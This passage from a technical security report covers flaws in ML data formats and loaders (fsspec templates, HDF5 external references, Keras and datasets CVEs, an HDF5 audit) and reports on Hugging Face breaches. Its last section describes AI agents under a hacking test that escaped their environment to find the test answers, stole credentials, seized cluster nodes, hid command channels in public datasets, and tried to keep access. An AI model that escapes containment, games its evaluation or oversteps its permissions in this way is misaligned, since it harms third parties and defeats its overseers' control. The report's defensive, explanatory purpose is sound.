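CERT/CC recommended `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, a version of the sandbox that also stops templates from changing the lists and dictionaries they receive. It received no reply from SGLang's maintainers, and its last update, on 27 April, mentioned no patch. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project adopted the recommended sandbox two days later, and version 0.5.11 includes the fix. Wiz lists a public demonstration of the attack but no confirmed use by attackers.

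A sandbox protects the computer that renders the template but not the conversation, so it doesn't stop poisoned templates like the ones Düzgün found.

### Templates in a dataset's list of addresses

Template expressions also appear in datasets, in places where a reader would expect a plain number. The Python library fsspec gives programs a single way to read files on a disk, a website or cloud storage. It can also read a few megabytes from the middle of an enormous file, which is useful for scientific archives. To do this, it uses a small reference file that lists the pieces of the dataset. Each entry gives the address of a data file, an offset (the number of bytes to skip) and the length of the piece.

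A large dataset can have a great many pieces, often at regular intervals. fsspec's *References specification* therefore allows a reference file to contain a rule for generating the entries. In the specification's own example, a variable `i` runs from 0 to 4, each piece is 1,000 bytes long, and the offset is:

`{{(i + 1) * 1000}}`

Jinja2 evaluates this once for each value of `i`. The result is five entries, with offsets of 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 and 5000.

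This arithmetic is harmless, but the field accepts any Jinja2 expression. fsspec evaluated the expression before converting the result to a whole number, so a harmful expression that returned non-numeric text would cause an error only after the harm was done. LMCache had the same flaw in how it handled pickled messages.

In version 2026.4.0, fsspec evaluated generated entries with Jinja2 without a sandbox. Its `simple_templates` setting, on by default, was meant to replace Jinja2 with plain text substitution, but it applied only to the addresses in ordinary entries. Keras's `safe_mode` had a similar gap.

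According to fsspec's *Changelog*, release 2026.6.0 stopped parsing these templates by default. In the source code as of August 2026, fsspec ignores generated entries unless the user turns them on, in which case it evaluates them in the sandbox. A reference file can also define abbreviations for long addresses. If an abbreviation contains an expression, Jinja2 may still evaluate it by default, but in the sandbox. The change should affect few users, since Kerchunk, a common tool for creating reference files, never produces files that need the old behaviour.

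In the July 2026 breach, a template injection in a dataset configuration helped an intruder run code on one of Hugging Face's workers. Forkast reports that the injected expression was in the offset field of an fsspec reference.

### Dataset loading scripts

Until 2025, a dataset on Hugging Face could come with a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the original data, unpacked it and produced the rows. Researchers publish data in many different layouts. A script let other people load any of them with a single call to `load_dataset`, but that call could run a stranger's program.

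Hugging Face faced the same risk on its own servers, because previewing such a dataset meant running its script. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company said it had disabled previews for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". It advised publishers to remove the script and use a supported format such as CSV or Parquet, a compact format for tables.

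Version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library, released in July 2025, removed support for scripts. According to the release notes, reproduced by NewReleases, this is a breaking change and the library no longer supports `trust_remote_code`, so users can't re-enable scripts by giving permission.

The removal didn't convert existing datasets. If the library finds an old script in a repository, it stops with an error. This happened to users of CoNLL-2003, a well-known collection of news text used to train programs to recognize names. A reply in *Cannot load Conll2003* recommended a script-free copy from another account, which works if the user trusts the person who made the copy. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a reply suggested installing a version of the library older than 4.0.0. That also works, but it brings back the risk Hugging Face had just removed.

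It is better for the publisher to convert the original dataset. In September 2025, a user asked for this on Hugging Face's issue tracker after BIGPATENT, a collection of patents, stopped loading. Someone soon proposed an update to the dataset's repository, but its owners still had to accept it. An example in one of Hugging Face's tutorials also stopped working because it used a dataset with a script.

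Transformers still has `trust_remote_code` because a new model design needs its code every time the model runs. With a dataset script, someone can run it once and publish the resulting table, so people who use the table don't need the script. Hugging Face can add popular model designs to Transformers, but until it does, users have to get the code from somewhere else.

### What counts as a value

A loader can safely let text in a configuration file influence which code runs. The entry `"model_type": "llama"` is safe because the loader looks up the word in a fixed list. Unit 42 similarly describes Hugging Face's core libraries as secure because they pass simple values to a predefined set of classes. The repaired versions of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok come close to this. Their files can still name a class, but the loaders accept only names the developers allow.

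A scanner cannot tell from the file alone whether a field is safe. It would also need to know which loader the user has, and which version. For example, the expression `{{(i + 1) * 1000}}` gives five offsets in fsspec but an error in a reader for fsspec's reference format by JuliaIO, a group that writes software for the Julia programming language. The JuliaIO reader stores abbreviations as plain text and rejects any file with generated entries.

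Reviewers can check a loader as Pluto Security did, by following each field from the file to where the program uses it. They should look for any point where the program imports code, calls a function by name or evaluates a template. If a field is supposed to contain a number, the loader should convert the value to a number immediately and stop if the conversion fails.

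## Format audits: how a data file can point to other files

Nothing in the HDF5 format calls a function, but an HDF5 file can contain the names of other files, and a program that reads it will open those too. An attacker could obtain somebody's password file this way without running any code, if the victim's own software fetches it. *A standardized file format and open-source analysis framework for Brillouin microscopy data* (2025) proposes an HDF5-based format for a type of light microscopy and counts HDF5's safety as an advantage. The format's developers think most of the risk of a direct attack is removed because, as far as they know, an HDF5 file "cannot host any piece of code that could be executed when opening it", but this does not rule out attacks that use references to other files.

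### Three ways out of an HDF5 file

An HDF5 file is organized like a small file system. It has groups, which resemble folders, and datasets, which are arrays of numbers or text. For each dataset, the file records the type of the values, the shape of the array and where the values are stored. The values are usually later in the same file, but HDF5 has three ways to store them elsewhere.

With external raw storage, an HDF5 dataset takes its bytes from another file, which can be of any kind. For example, if a telescope writes its measurements as plain numbers into a 500-gigabyte file, the observatory can create a small HDF5 file that describes the array and names the large file, instead of copying the data. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in its post *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that this feature dates from HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998.

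An external link is an entry in a group that points to a group or dataset in another HDF5 file. A climate project might keep one file for each year and an index file that links to each one, so a program only has to open the index.

A virtual dataset combines pieces of datasets from several HDF5 files into one array. For example, an X-ray detector with four panels may write four files at once because writing to a single file would be too slow. A virtual dataset then presents the panels as one image.

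Whether an HDF5 file uses an external link, a virtual dataset or external raw storage, the requesting program receives an ordinary array. Scientists value this because their analysis code works the same way wherever the data is stored. It also means that a programmer can unintentionally write an application that opens other files. External raw storage carries the most risk because it can point to any file the program has permission to read, whereas external links and virtual datasets can only point to other HDF5 files.

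### One reference, step by step

Suppose a computer has a text file called `notes.txt` that contains the twelve characters `Meet at noon`. In the same folder is an HDF5 file with one dataset, which has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| External file | `notes.txt` |
| Offset | 8 bytes |
| Length | 4 bytes |
| Type of value | Whole numbers of one byte each |
| Shape | 4 values |

When a program reads the dataset, the HDF5 library opens `notes.txt`, skips eight bytes, reads the next four and returns the array 110, 111, 111, 110. These are the standard character codes for the letters n, o, o and n. The library can't check whether the bytes were meant as measurements, because a file of raw numbers has no label identifying its contents.

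If the dataset's type were a 32-bit floating-point number, the same four bytes would be read as a single value of about 1.85 × 10²⁸. Anyone can convert that number back into the word "noon" without losing anything, even though it looks like nonsense.

Whoever made the HDF5 file only had to know or guess the path to `notes.txt`, without having a copy of it, and many systems keep important files in the same standard places. The library looks for the path on whichever machine opens the HDF5 file, and the operating system checks the permissions of the program reading it. In the July 2026 breach, a Hugging Face worker returned its own environment settings, including credentials, as rows of a dataset in this way.

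A hub that displays previews returns the stolen bytes directly to the uploader. If the file is opened on a downloader's machine, the bytes stay on that machine until the victim shares them.

### Three repairs to Keras

The newer `.keras` format is an archive with an HDF5 weights file inside, so people who avoid the old `.h5` models may still be loading HDF5. GitHub's *GHSA-3M4Q-JMJ6-R34Q* (2026), a security advisory published on 18 February, describes how such a file could use external raw storage to copy a local file into a model's weights (CVE-2026-1669). The `safe_mode` setting didn't prevent this, because it controls how Keras rebuilds layers and functions, and Keras loads the weights separately.

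The advisory gives two main ways for the copied bytes to leave the victim's machine. The victim may save the model again and share the new file, which contains the bytes. Or the victim may let other people use the model, whose output can reveal the bytes. Many layers multiply their input by one set of weights and then add another set, called the bias. If every input is zero, the layer's output is just the bias, so an attacker who had arranged for a file's contents to become the bias could read them from the output.

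The advisory also reports reading a plain-text system file through an external link. This is hard to reconcile with how external links work, because HDF5 has to open the target as an HDF5 file. Later records of Keras flaws also mention only HDF5 files as targets. The result for external raw storage doesn't have this problem.

Keras's developers fixed the flaw in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, but the new check didn't test whether a dataset was virtual. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), published on 1 July, a malicious model could therefore still read other HDF5 files on the victim's machine.

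A flaw involving external links followed a month later. Keras already had two helper functions that rejected links leading out of a file. As OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026) explains, `keras.saving.load_weights` and a tool for editing weights files didn't use these helpers, so they followed such links.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Type of reference | What was missing | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
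| CVE-2026-1669 | 18 February | External raw storage, external links | A rule against external data in weights files | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | 1 July | Virtual datasets | A check for this type of reference | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | 2 August | External links | Use of the existing check in two places | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

It is unclear whether version 3.14.1 is vulnerable. The record for CVE-2026-9335 lists versions up to 3.14.0 as vulnerable but gives 3.15.0 as the fix, and NVD's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026), the US government's entry for the same flaw, lists no fixed version. Users should treat 3.14.1 as vulnerable and install 3.15.0 or, on the older branch, 3.12.3.

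The virtual dataset flaw is a typical denylist failure. The developers could have avoided it by accepting only datasets whose bytes are in the file itself. That rule wouldn't have prevented CVE-2026-9335, though, because `load_weights` skipped a check that already existed. To prevent that kind of flaw, the check has to be in code that every read passes through, which for Keras is the underlying HDF5 library.

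None of these records mentions a real attack on Keras users.

### The same mistake outside HDF5

ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning libraries, has a feature very similar to external raw storage. A single ONNX file can't be larger than two gigabytes, so big models keep their weights in separate files, and the entry for each tensor then gives a location, an offset and a length. The location should be a path inside the model's folder, but versions of the `onnx` Python package before 1.13.0 didn't enforce this (CVE-2022-25882). The fix was incomplete, and a bypass affecting versions up to 1.15.0 became public in 2024 (CVE-2024-27318).

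Hugging Face's `datasets` library had a flaw of this kind in how it loads a folder of images or recordings. Such a folder can include a table with a `file_name` column, which connects each file to its caption or label. The library joined each name to the folder's path without checking where the result led. If the folder is `/home/ana/birds`, the names work out like this:

| Name in the table | File that the library opens |
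|---|---|
| `robin.jpg` | `/home/ana/birds/robin.jpg` |
| `../notes.txt` | `/home/ana/notes.txt` |

The two dots stand for the folder above. Security researchers call this technique path traversal. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), published on 24 July, the outside file's contents end up in the output when the user calls `save_to_disk` or `push_to_hub`. Because `push_to_hub` uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, victims could publish their own private files without noticing. A library can prevent this by working out the complete path before opening a file and refusing to open it if it lies outside the allowed folder.

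The record's description lists version 5.0.0 as vulnerable, but its machine-readable data lists 5.0.0 as both affected and fixed. An automatic checker that relies on the "fixed" entry could wrongly clear an installation of 5.0.0.

A related flaw in the same library let an attacker write files instead of reading them. When `datasets` unpacked an archive, it wrote to a predictable place in its cache and followed any symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another path) it found there. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), an attacker could place a link there in advance to redirect the unpacked files, perhaps overwriting an important file. The attacker must already be able to write to the victim's cache, which is realistic on a research cluster where many people share a cache but unlikely on a personal laptop. A stranger who can only upload a dataset couldn't do it. The severity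 scores reflect this difference, at 6.9 out of 10 for the path traversal and 4.4 for the symbolic links.

### The audit of HDF5

On 31 August 2026, seven weeks after the July breach, the HDF Group released an audit of HDF5 and the software around it. In *HDF5 Audit Report*, Heber and Pourmal (2026) try to find recurring weaknesses and determine who could fix each one. Gerd Heber is the HDF Group's executive director and Elena Pourmal works for the company Lifeboat, so the audit is largely a maintainer's examination of its own product. The US National Science Foundation paid for it.

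The auditors worked mainly from public documents, including the format's specification, selected source code, vulnerability records and incident reports. For each finding, they described a specific scenario, including the affected version or service and the conditions an attack or accident would need. They then rated its impact and exposure on four-step scales. Impact ranges from limited to severe. Exposure ranges from exceptional, where several unusual conditions must coincide, to routine, where the problem arises in normal operation. A fixed table converts each pair of ratings into a tier. For example, a finding with serious impact is rated High if its exposure is constrained and Critical if its exposure is routine.

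This produced 14 formal findings:

| Tier | Findings | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | A dataset service follows external raw storage in uploads and returns local files |
| High | 4 | Malformed files corrupt memory in older HDF5 versions; Keras runs code from old-format models despite `safe_mode`; Keras reads local files through external references; TensorFlow loads plugins from an unsafe location |
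| Moderate to High | 4 | A malicious file crashes the `h5dump` tool and might take control of it; names and labels in a file reveal private information; a full disk damages a file during writing; a crash or power cut does the same |
| Moderate | 5 | Malformed files crash or overload the program reading them; Keras runs out of memory on a huge declared array; archived data becomes unreadable because a plugin has disappeared; new HDF5 versions reject files that older ones accepted (two cases) |

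Six of the 14 involve no attacker at all.

The Critical rating applies to Hugging Face's dataset service as it was in July 2026, and to any other service that automatically follows references in strangers' files while it has access to sensitive files of its own. It doesn't apply to HDF5 as a format. Nor does it apply to Hugging Face's current service, because the company says it has fixed the problem and Heber and Pourmal didn't test the fix. The similar flaw in Keras has an equally serious impact, but they rated it only High because somebody has to choose a malicious model and load it, whereas the dataset service opened uploads automatically.

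The count of 14 doesn't measure how safe HDF5 is. Heber and Pourmal chose cases that illustrate a problem, didn't estimate how many installations are vulnerable, and generally didn't reproduce the flaws themselves. Seven of the ratings are provisional. Four more observations have no rating because the evidence was too thin, which the auditors stress doesn't mean the risk is low. They also acknowledge that their coverage of accidents is patchy. The HDF Group keeps a separate list of 16 hazards that can damage data without an attacker, and ten of those have no counterpart in the audit. The audit is more useful for showing how HDF5 software has failed in the past.

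### When a program believes the file's numbers

Past flaws in the HDF5 library and its official tools arose because the code used the many sizes, counts and offsets in an HDF5 file before checking that they made sense. The library is written in C, so a malicious file may be able to overwrite the program's memory, as with GGUF readers.

Suppose a file declares a list of 1,073,741,825 entries of four bytes each, which needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. If the program calculates this size with 32-bit numbers, it can only count up to 4,294,967,295 before starting again at zero, so it gets 4. The program reserves four bytes and then starts copying in a list of four gigabytes.

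Such a program often just crashes, but the result can be worse. Heber and Pourmal cite a flaw in HDF5 1.8.16 in which the number of array dimensions stated in a file could make the library write outside its reserved memory, possibly allowing code execution. The microscopy developers were right that HDF5 has no place for executable code, but a bug in the program that reads a file can still allow the file to run code.

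Inspection tools have had such bugs too. `h5dump` prints the contents of an HDF5 file as text, so a cautious person might well run it first on an untrusted file. In HDF5 1.14.1-2 and earlier, a malicious file could make `h5dump` use memory it had already freed. The tool crashed in tests, and nobody has established whether an attacker could do more than crash it.

The auditors also found places where HDF5 appears to rely on an assertion to check a value from the file. An assertion stops a C program if a condition that should be true is false. Assertions are meant for catching mistakes during development, and the usual settings for building a release remove them. One value checked this way is the size of the records in an index. Without the assertion, a size of zero causes a division by zero, which crashes the program. The auditors found this in a development version of HDF5 2.3.0 and don't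 know whether any supported release behaves the same way. A quick estimate put the number of similar places at 50 to 100, but no one has reviewed them all, so this is one of the four observations without a rating.

A file can also cause trouble with a valid array size. HDF5 lets a file leave out parts of an array that nobody has filled in, and the library supplies a default value, usually zero, when a program reads them. This suits data such as a map of the ocean floor on which ships have surveyed only a few strips, but it also lets a tiny file describe an enormous array.

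Take a dataset with a million rows and a million columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers:

1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4,000,000,000,000 bytes

A four-terabyte array would take up about 62 times the memory of a server with 64 gigabytes. A file can describe that array with two numbers for its shape and some general structure, which might come to four kilobytes in all. Loading the whole array would take a billion times as much memory as the file takes on disk.

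Keras had this weakness in versions 3.0.0 to 3.12.0 and in 3.13 before 3.13.2 (CVE-2026-0897). When it loaded the weights from a `.keras` archive, it reserved memory for whatever shape the file declared, and an extreme shape crashed Python. Heber and Pourmal rate this Moderate because the victim loses a running program but no data or secrets. The disruption could be greater for a hub, where one upload might repeatedly crash a worker that other users depend on.

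Safetensors mostly avoids the problem because its loader compares each tensor's shape with the number of bytes in the file, so a four-terabyte tensor would need a four-terabyte file. An HDF5 program can't apply that test without also rejecting legitimate arrays that are compressed or partly filled. It can instead multiply the dimensions before reserving memory and stop if the result exceeds a fixed limit, as long as it uses an integer type wide enough not to overflow.

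### Plugins that a file can call for

HDF5 files may use compression methods that the standard library doesn't include. The file then records an identifying number for the method, and the library searches certain folders for a matching plugin. A plugin is compiled code that runs inside the program reading the file. A data file can therefore determine which plugin the library loads, although it can't supply the plugin.

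Those folders are dangerous if an attacker can write to them. TensorFlow 2.17.0 looked for HDF5 plugins in an unsecured location (CVE-2026-2492). Somebody with an ordinary account on the same computer could put a malicious plugin there, and TensorFlow would run it with the permissions of whoever was using TensorFlow. The auditors rate this High. As with the symbolic links in `datasets`, the attacker must already have access to the machine, so an upload to a hub wouldn't be enough.

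TensorFlow's developers responded by disabling the loading of HDF5 plugins. HDF5 has a function for this, which can block individual plugins or whole classes of them, according to The HDF Group's *H5PLset_loading_state*. When the Hugging Face breach happened, HDF5 had no equivalent setting for references to other files.

### Was it a vulnerability in HDF5?

After the July breach, people disagreed about what to call the feature that had exposed Hugging Face's files. The HDF Group objected to a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which a speaker referred to "a vulnerability in HDF5 dataset parsing" and "the HDF5 vulnerability". The group didn't name the talk, but it was probably the 5 August briefing on the incident by two OpenAI employees, which noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes.

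In its reply of 23 August, the HDF Group pointed out that the uploaded files were valid and that the library had handled them as documented. The library has no permissions of its own, so the access to sensitive files came from Hugging Face's service. The HDF Group therefore calls the service a confused deputy and says the vulnerability lies there.

An engineer who hears external raw storage described as a vulnerability in HDF5 will look for a new version of the library and may consider the matter closed after installing it. Updating would have achieved nothing, because the library had no bug to fix. An engineer who thinks of the problem as a confused deputy will ask which files the worker can read and whether it needs to follow references at all. Heber (2026), writing a month before the audit, notes that Hugging Face solved the problem by changing its own dataset software, not by updating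 HDF5.

The HDF Group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the facts of the external-storage attack support it. OpenAI's written account is also closer to the HDF Group's view than the phrases from the talk are, because it refers to vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Still, a feature can work as designed after the design has stopped suiting its users, and Heber concedes that "working as designed" doesn't resolve the issue. In 1998 the people exchanging HDF5 files were mostly scientists who trusted one another, but now public websites open files from anybody. The maintainers of h5py, the main Python interface to HDF5, considered checking every dataset for external storage and found it possible but laborious. They advised people to open untrusted files in a sandbox and asked the HDF Group for options to disable external file access in the library itself.

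The history of Keras is a good argument for such options. Its developers knew about the problem by February and still needed three rounds of fixes, and every other application that opens strangers' HDF5 files has the same work to do. A single setting in the library could cover all three kinds of reference. It would have to be optional, or at least easy to reverse, because observatories and laboratories depend on these features. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks developers which kinds of reference their work requires and what an "untrusted-file profile" should block. The profile was still a proposal at the time of the audit.

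The HDF Group says in its reply that the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5, but this may conflict with OpenAI's technical account. OpenAI reports that an agent also used a different HDF5 technique to make a Hugging Face worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory, a fault known as a heap over-read. OpenAI doesn't identify the software responsible, which could be the HDF5 library, h5py or some other code on the worker. The HDF Group may have meant only the external-storage files, and about those it appears to be right. If the over-read did come from the HDF5 library, however, that part of the attack exploited an ordinary vulnerability in HDF5, and the remedy would be a patch.

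## Case reports: platforms breached through uploaded files

Public reports of someone breaching a working platform through uploaded files are much rarer than reports of flaws in formats and loaders. Two security companies demonstrated such attacks in 2024, and attackers carried one out in the July 2026 breach. All three cases happened at Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that other hubs are safer, because Hugging Face is the largest hub and published far more about its breach than companies usually do.

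### Two demonstrations in 2024

Hugging Face's Inference API runs models on the company's own servers, so people can use them without downloading them. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model and used it to take over the service that ran custom models.

Wiz uploaded the malicious model as a private model, so the attack didn't depend on another user finding or trusting it. Running the model through the Inference API gave Wiz a reverse shell on Hugging Face's server. Wiz then obtained credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a rented server information about itself and temporary credentials for the provider's other services. Unless access is blocked, any program on the server can request these credentials without a password, including one that an intruder controls.

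Hugging Face ran the models on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers and keeps each program in its own compartment, called a pod. Common configuration mistakes let the researchers move from their own pod to other customers' models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on Hugging Face).

Wiz's second attack used Spaces. A user can create a Space by supplying a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building the application, and Wiz wrote one that ran malicious code on Hugging Face's servers. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*, an attacker could have used the flaws to tamper with container registries, which store finished applications.

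Both services existed to run strangers' code, so the failure was that one customer's code could reach what belonged to others. In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, recommended isolating customers from each other. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems. It also began using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and mistakes in its cloud settings.

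The other demonstration was an attack on a Hugging Face Space meant to make models safer by converting them to safetensors. The Space's bot account offered the converted files to repository owners as pull requests, which are proposed changes that an owner can accept or reject. The service had to open the original model to convert it, and HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how a hijacked model could take over the service at that point. The attacker could then impersonate the bot, propose changes to any repository on the platform, and alter other models that people submitted for conversion.

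Users had to enter an access token to convert a private repository. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* reports that an attacker could steal these tokens and use them to read the owners' private models and datasets. The "millions" in the title are presumably everyone who might have downloaded an altered model. A repository's owner would first have had to accept the bot's change, but many might well have done so because the bot was known for harmless conversions.

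An attacker could have stolen much less if the service had opened each model in a fresh environment without the bot's credentials or anyone else's token.

### The breach of July 2026

The first public report of the July breach came out on the 16th, while the investigation was still under way, and Hugging Face's much more detailed *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on the 27th. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They had escaped their test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's reports describe a single agent, but OpenAI found that several agents in separate test runs had taken part, sharing techniques and stolen credentials.

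Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up a base on an outside server |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
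| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's workers and clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of the four and a half days.

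The company could reconstruct so much because it obtained some of the agents' own logs. While stopping the attack, its staff retrieved the logs from the outside server the agents had used as a base and matched them with Hugging Face's records, according to the summary quoted by Schneier on Security.

### From an upload to a running program

The agents could upload files through other people's accounts. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform.

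Their first attempt on a worker failed. They uploaded a dataset configuration that gave web addresses as the location of the data, including the address of the cloud metadata service. If the worker had fetched that address, it might have returned its server's credentials as rows of a table. But the `datasets` library had an allowlist of addresses and refused all of these requests, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential management software.

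On 11 July the agents switched from having the worker fetch data over the network to having it open local files. They uploaded a dataset of HDF5 files whose external raw storage pointed to files on the worker itself. The allowlist checked web addresses, so it didn't apply to local files, and no other control limited which files the worker could open. The hub's preview service returned the contents of three files, one with the worker's environment settings and two with its source code.

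Programs often receive passwords through environment variables, because this is convenient and nearly all software supports it. This worker's variables included kels for Amazon's cloud and a permanent password for an internal database. Delinea notes that environment variables have no access control of their own, no expiry date and no record of who has read them. The agents learned from the source code how the worker turned a configuration into actions.

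Delinea considers this file read more instructive than the code execution that followed. That view suits Delinea's commercial interests, but it is reasonable. Assessing a flaw that only lets an attacker read files requires knowing what those files contain, and here they contained working credentials.

The next route in was the template injection in an fsspec reference file. OpenAI reports that an agent first confirmed, without running a command, that an expression in the file could run one, and that an agent soon used the same method to run a command on a production worker. The missing control was a sandbox for the template engine.

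By OpenAI's count, its agents eventually ran code on 41 dataset workers. For much of the attack, the agents controlled these workers through Hugging Face itself. A program on each worker checked a public dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Dataset workers have to exchange data with the hub to do their job, so blocking all other outgoing traffic wouldn't necessarily have cut this connection.

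The agents also passed messages through other public services, including text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests. Hatagale notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that closing one of these channels would only have moved the traffic to another.

### From one worker to the clusters

Kubernetes by default gives every pod a token that identifies its program to the cluster. According to Delinea's timeline, the agents read the worker's token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July. They also requested the node's credentials from the metadata service and got them. The allowlist had blocked the same address earlier, but it applied only to requests made by the `datasets` library, and the agents sent this request with their own code. Hugging Face had not blocked pods from reaching the metadata service.

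With those credentials, the agents could present themselves to the cluster as the node. According to OpenAI, one agent tried to read the cluster's stored secrets this way and was refused. But the agents could use the node's identity to request new tokens for other programs, including a storage driver, which connects disks to pods.

The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. Kubernetes can check each new pod against an admission policy and reject dangerous ones, but Hugging Face had no policy against pods with special privileges. At 19:53 the agents created a pod with access to the node's entire file system, which gave them full control of that server. They then took over eleven nodes and set their pods to start again if anyone deleted them.

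Six minutes after gaining control of the first node, the attackers logged in to the internal database with the permanent password from the worker's settings. Between 20:23 and 21:32 they read the cluster's stored secrets, including one entry that held 136 keys. Hugging Face traced everything that followed, on that day and the next, to this moment.

One of the 136 keys was for the company's private network. The agents used it to register their own devices there 181 times over the whole attack. Another was for an internal broker, a service that connects to the clusters on behalf of other users and programs. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the broker the same credential for every cluster it served, with the highest level of administrator rights. At 22:43 the agents used this credential to become administrators of two clusters within a second.

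That was 12 hours and 33 minutes after they read the worker's token. OpenAI also says it took under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator access.

Delinea divides the attack on Hugging Face into twelve steps and argues that none of them defeated an authentication check. The agents read credentials that were within reach, or used credentials they had already read to request new ones. The template injection was a software flaw that needed a fix, but it could have given them access to little more than one worker if that worker had held few secrets and its pod had been properly confined.

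The agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens. A stolen token eventually expires, but anyone who holds the signing key can make new tokens that look genuine until the key is replaced.

### What the agents reached

The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and they mostly took those. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two collections of hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that one of its agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive from CyberGym, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

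They also read the dataset service's internal database. The customer records involved were operational data about searches. The audit log showed no changes from the captured nodes, and network records showed no bulk copying.

Several controls held even after the agents had become administrators elsewhere. The agents never reached the hub's main production database, which accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. The node's cloud account lacked permission to change anything in the company's cloud. The agents had tried the most destructive changes only with a test option that checks whether a change would be possible without making it. Hugging Face's systems also blocked 84 operations against the credential store and the clusters' encryption keys.

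The agents gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. They opened a draft pull request in a private repository to try to get into the system that builds and tests the company's software. Nobody merged the pull request, and the company's published packages and container images matched their expected digital fingerprints. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

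### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. Several tools produced warnings, including one that watches running programs, and an AI system combined them and identified an attack. But it rated the alert too low to page the on-call team, and the company said it lost "precious time in the response" as a result. Most of the break-in took place over a weekend, when fewer people are likely to look at an alert without being paged.

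noze's summary says that the monitoring failed to connect the separate warnings. This is probably a misreading, because both Delinea and Hatagale report that the connection worked and the escalation failed. Hugging Face had also written on 16 July that the combination of signals was what revealed the breach. The distinction affects the remedy, since better sensors wouldn't have helped with an alert that nobody saw.

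Once the security team was involved, it identified the dataset service as the entry point and cut off access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday.

A small share of the agents' actions did most of the damage. By Delinea's count, 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions belonged to the three phases in which the agents moved through the internal systems. Hatagale counts 56 that copied data out. Thousands of others achieved nothing. Hatagale argues that judging each action separately works poorly against an attacker who can fail so often and keep going, and recommends alerts for activity too fast for a human to sustain. The large number of failures might then help the defenders.

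The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, so the first automatic search of the records found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. The model worked out the scrambling method, and Hugging Face could then see which credentials it had to replace.

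### Repairs

The repairs that Hugging Face announced on 16 July and in the later timeline cover nearly every stage of the attack:

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dataset files could make a worker read local files or run code | Closed the routes that the agents had used |
| Pods could reach the cloud metadata service | Blocked this for all pods |
| Clusters accepted pods with dangerous privileges | Introduced stricter admission rules |
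| Programs held permanent passwords and keys | Replaced all credentials used by the infrastructure, and moved more programs to temporary ones |
| The broker used one powerful credential for many clusters | Shut the broker down and began rebuilding it |
| Stolen credentials worked from outside servers | Promised tighter limits on where credentials work, and a tool to flag unexpected use |
| A serious alert didn't page anyone | Changed alerting to page a responder within minutes on any day |
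| The agents might still have had access somewhere | Rebuilt the captured nodes and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster |

Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters that the agents had never entered. Delinea explains that a company with long-lived, shared credentials can't prove where an intruder didn't go, so it has to assume the worst. Temporary credentials with narrow permissions would have limited both the breach and the clean-up. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* later reported that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, which is more than the July reports suggest.

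The company also advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### Where the accounts differ

On 16 July, Hugging Face said that the malicious dataset had run code in two ways, through a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. In a timeline published eleven days later, it described the first as a file read that ran no code. The later version is almost certainly right, because it is based on a detailed reconstruction and agrees with OpenAI's account of the same step. The security company Elastic also treats the timeline as a clarification of the first report.

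The difference matters to anyone protecting a similar service. An engineer who had read only the first report might blame dataset loading scripts and check that remote code was off, which would not have stopped an HDF5 file from pointing to the worker's own settings.

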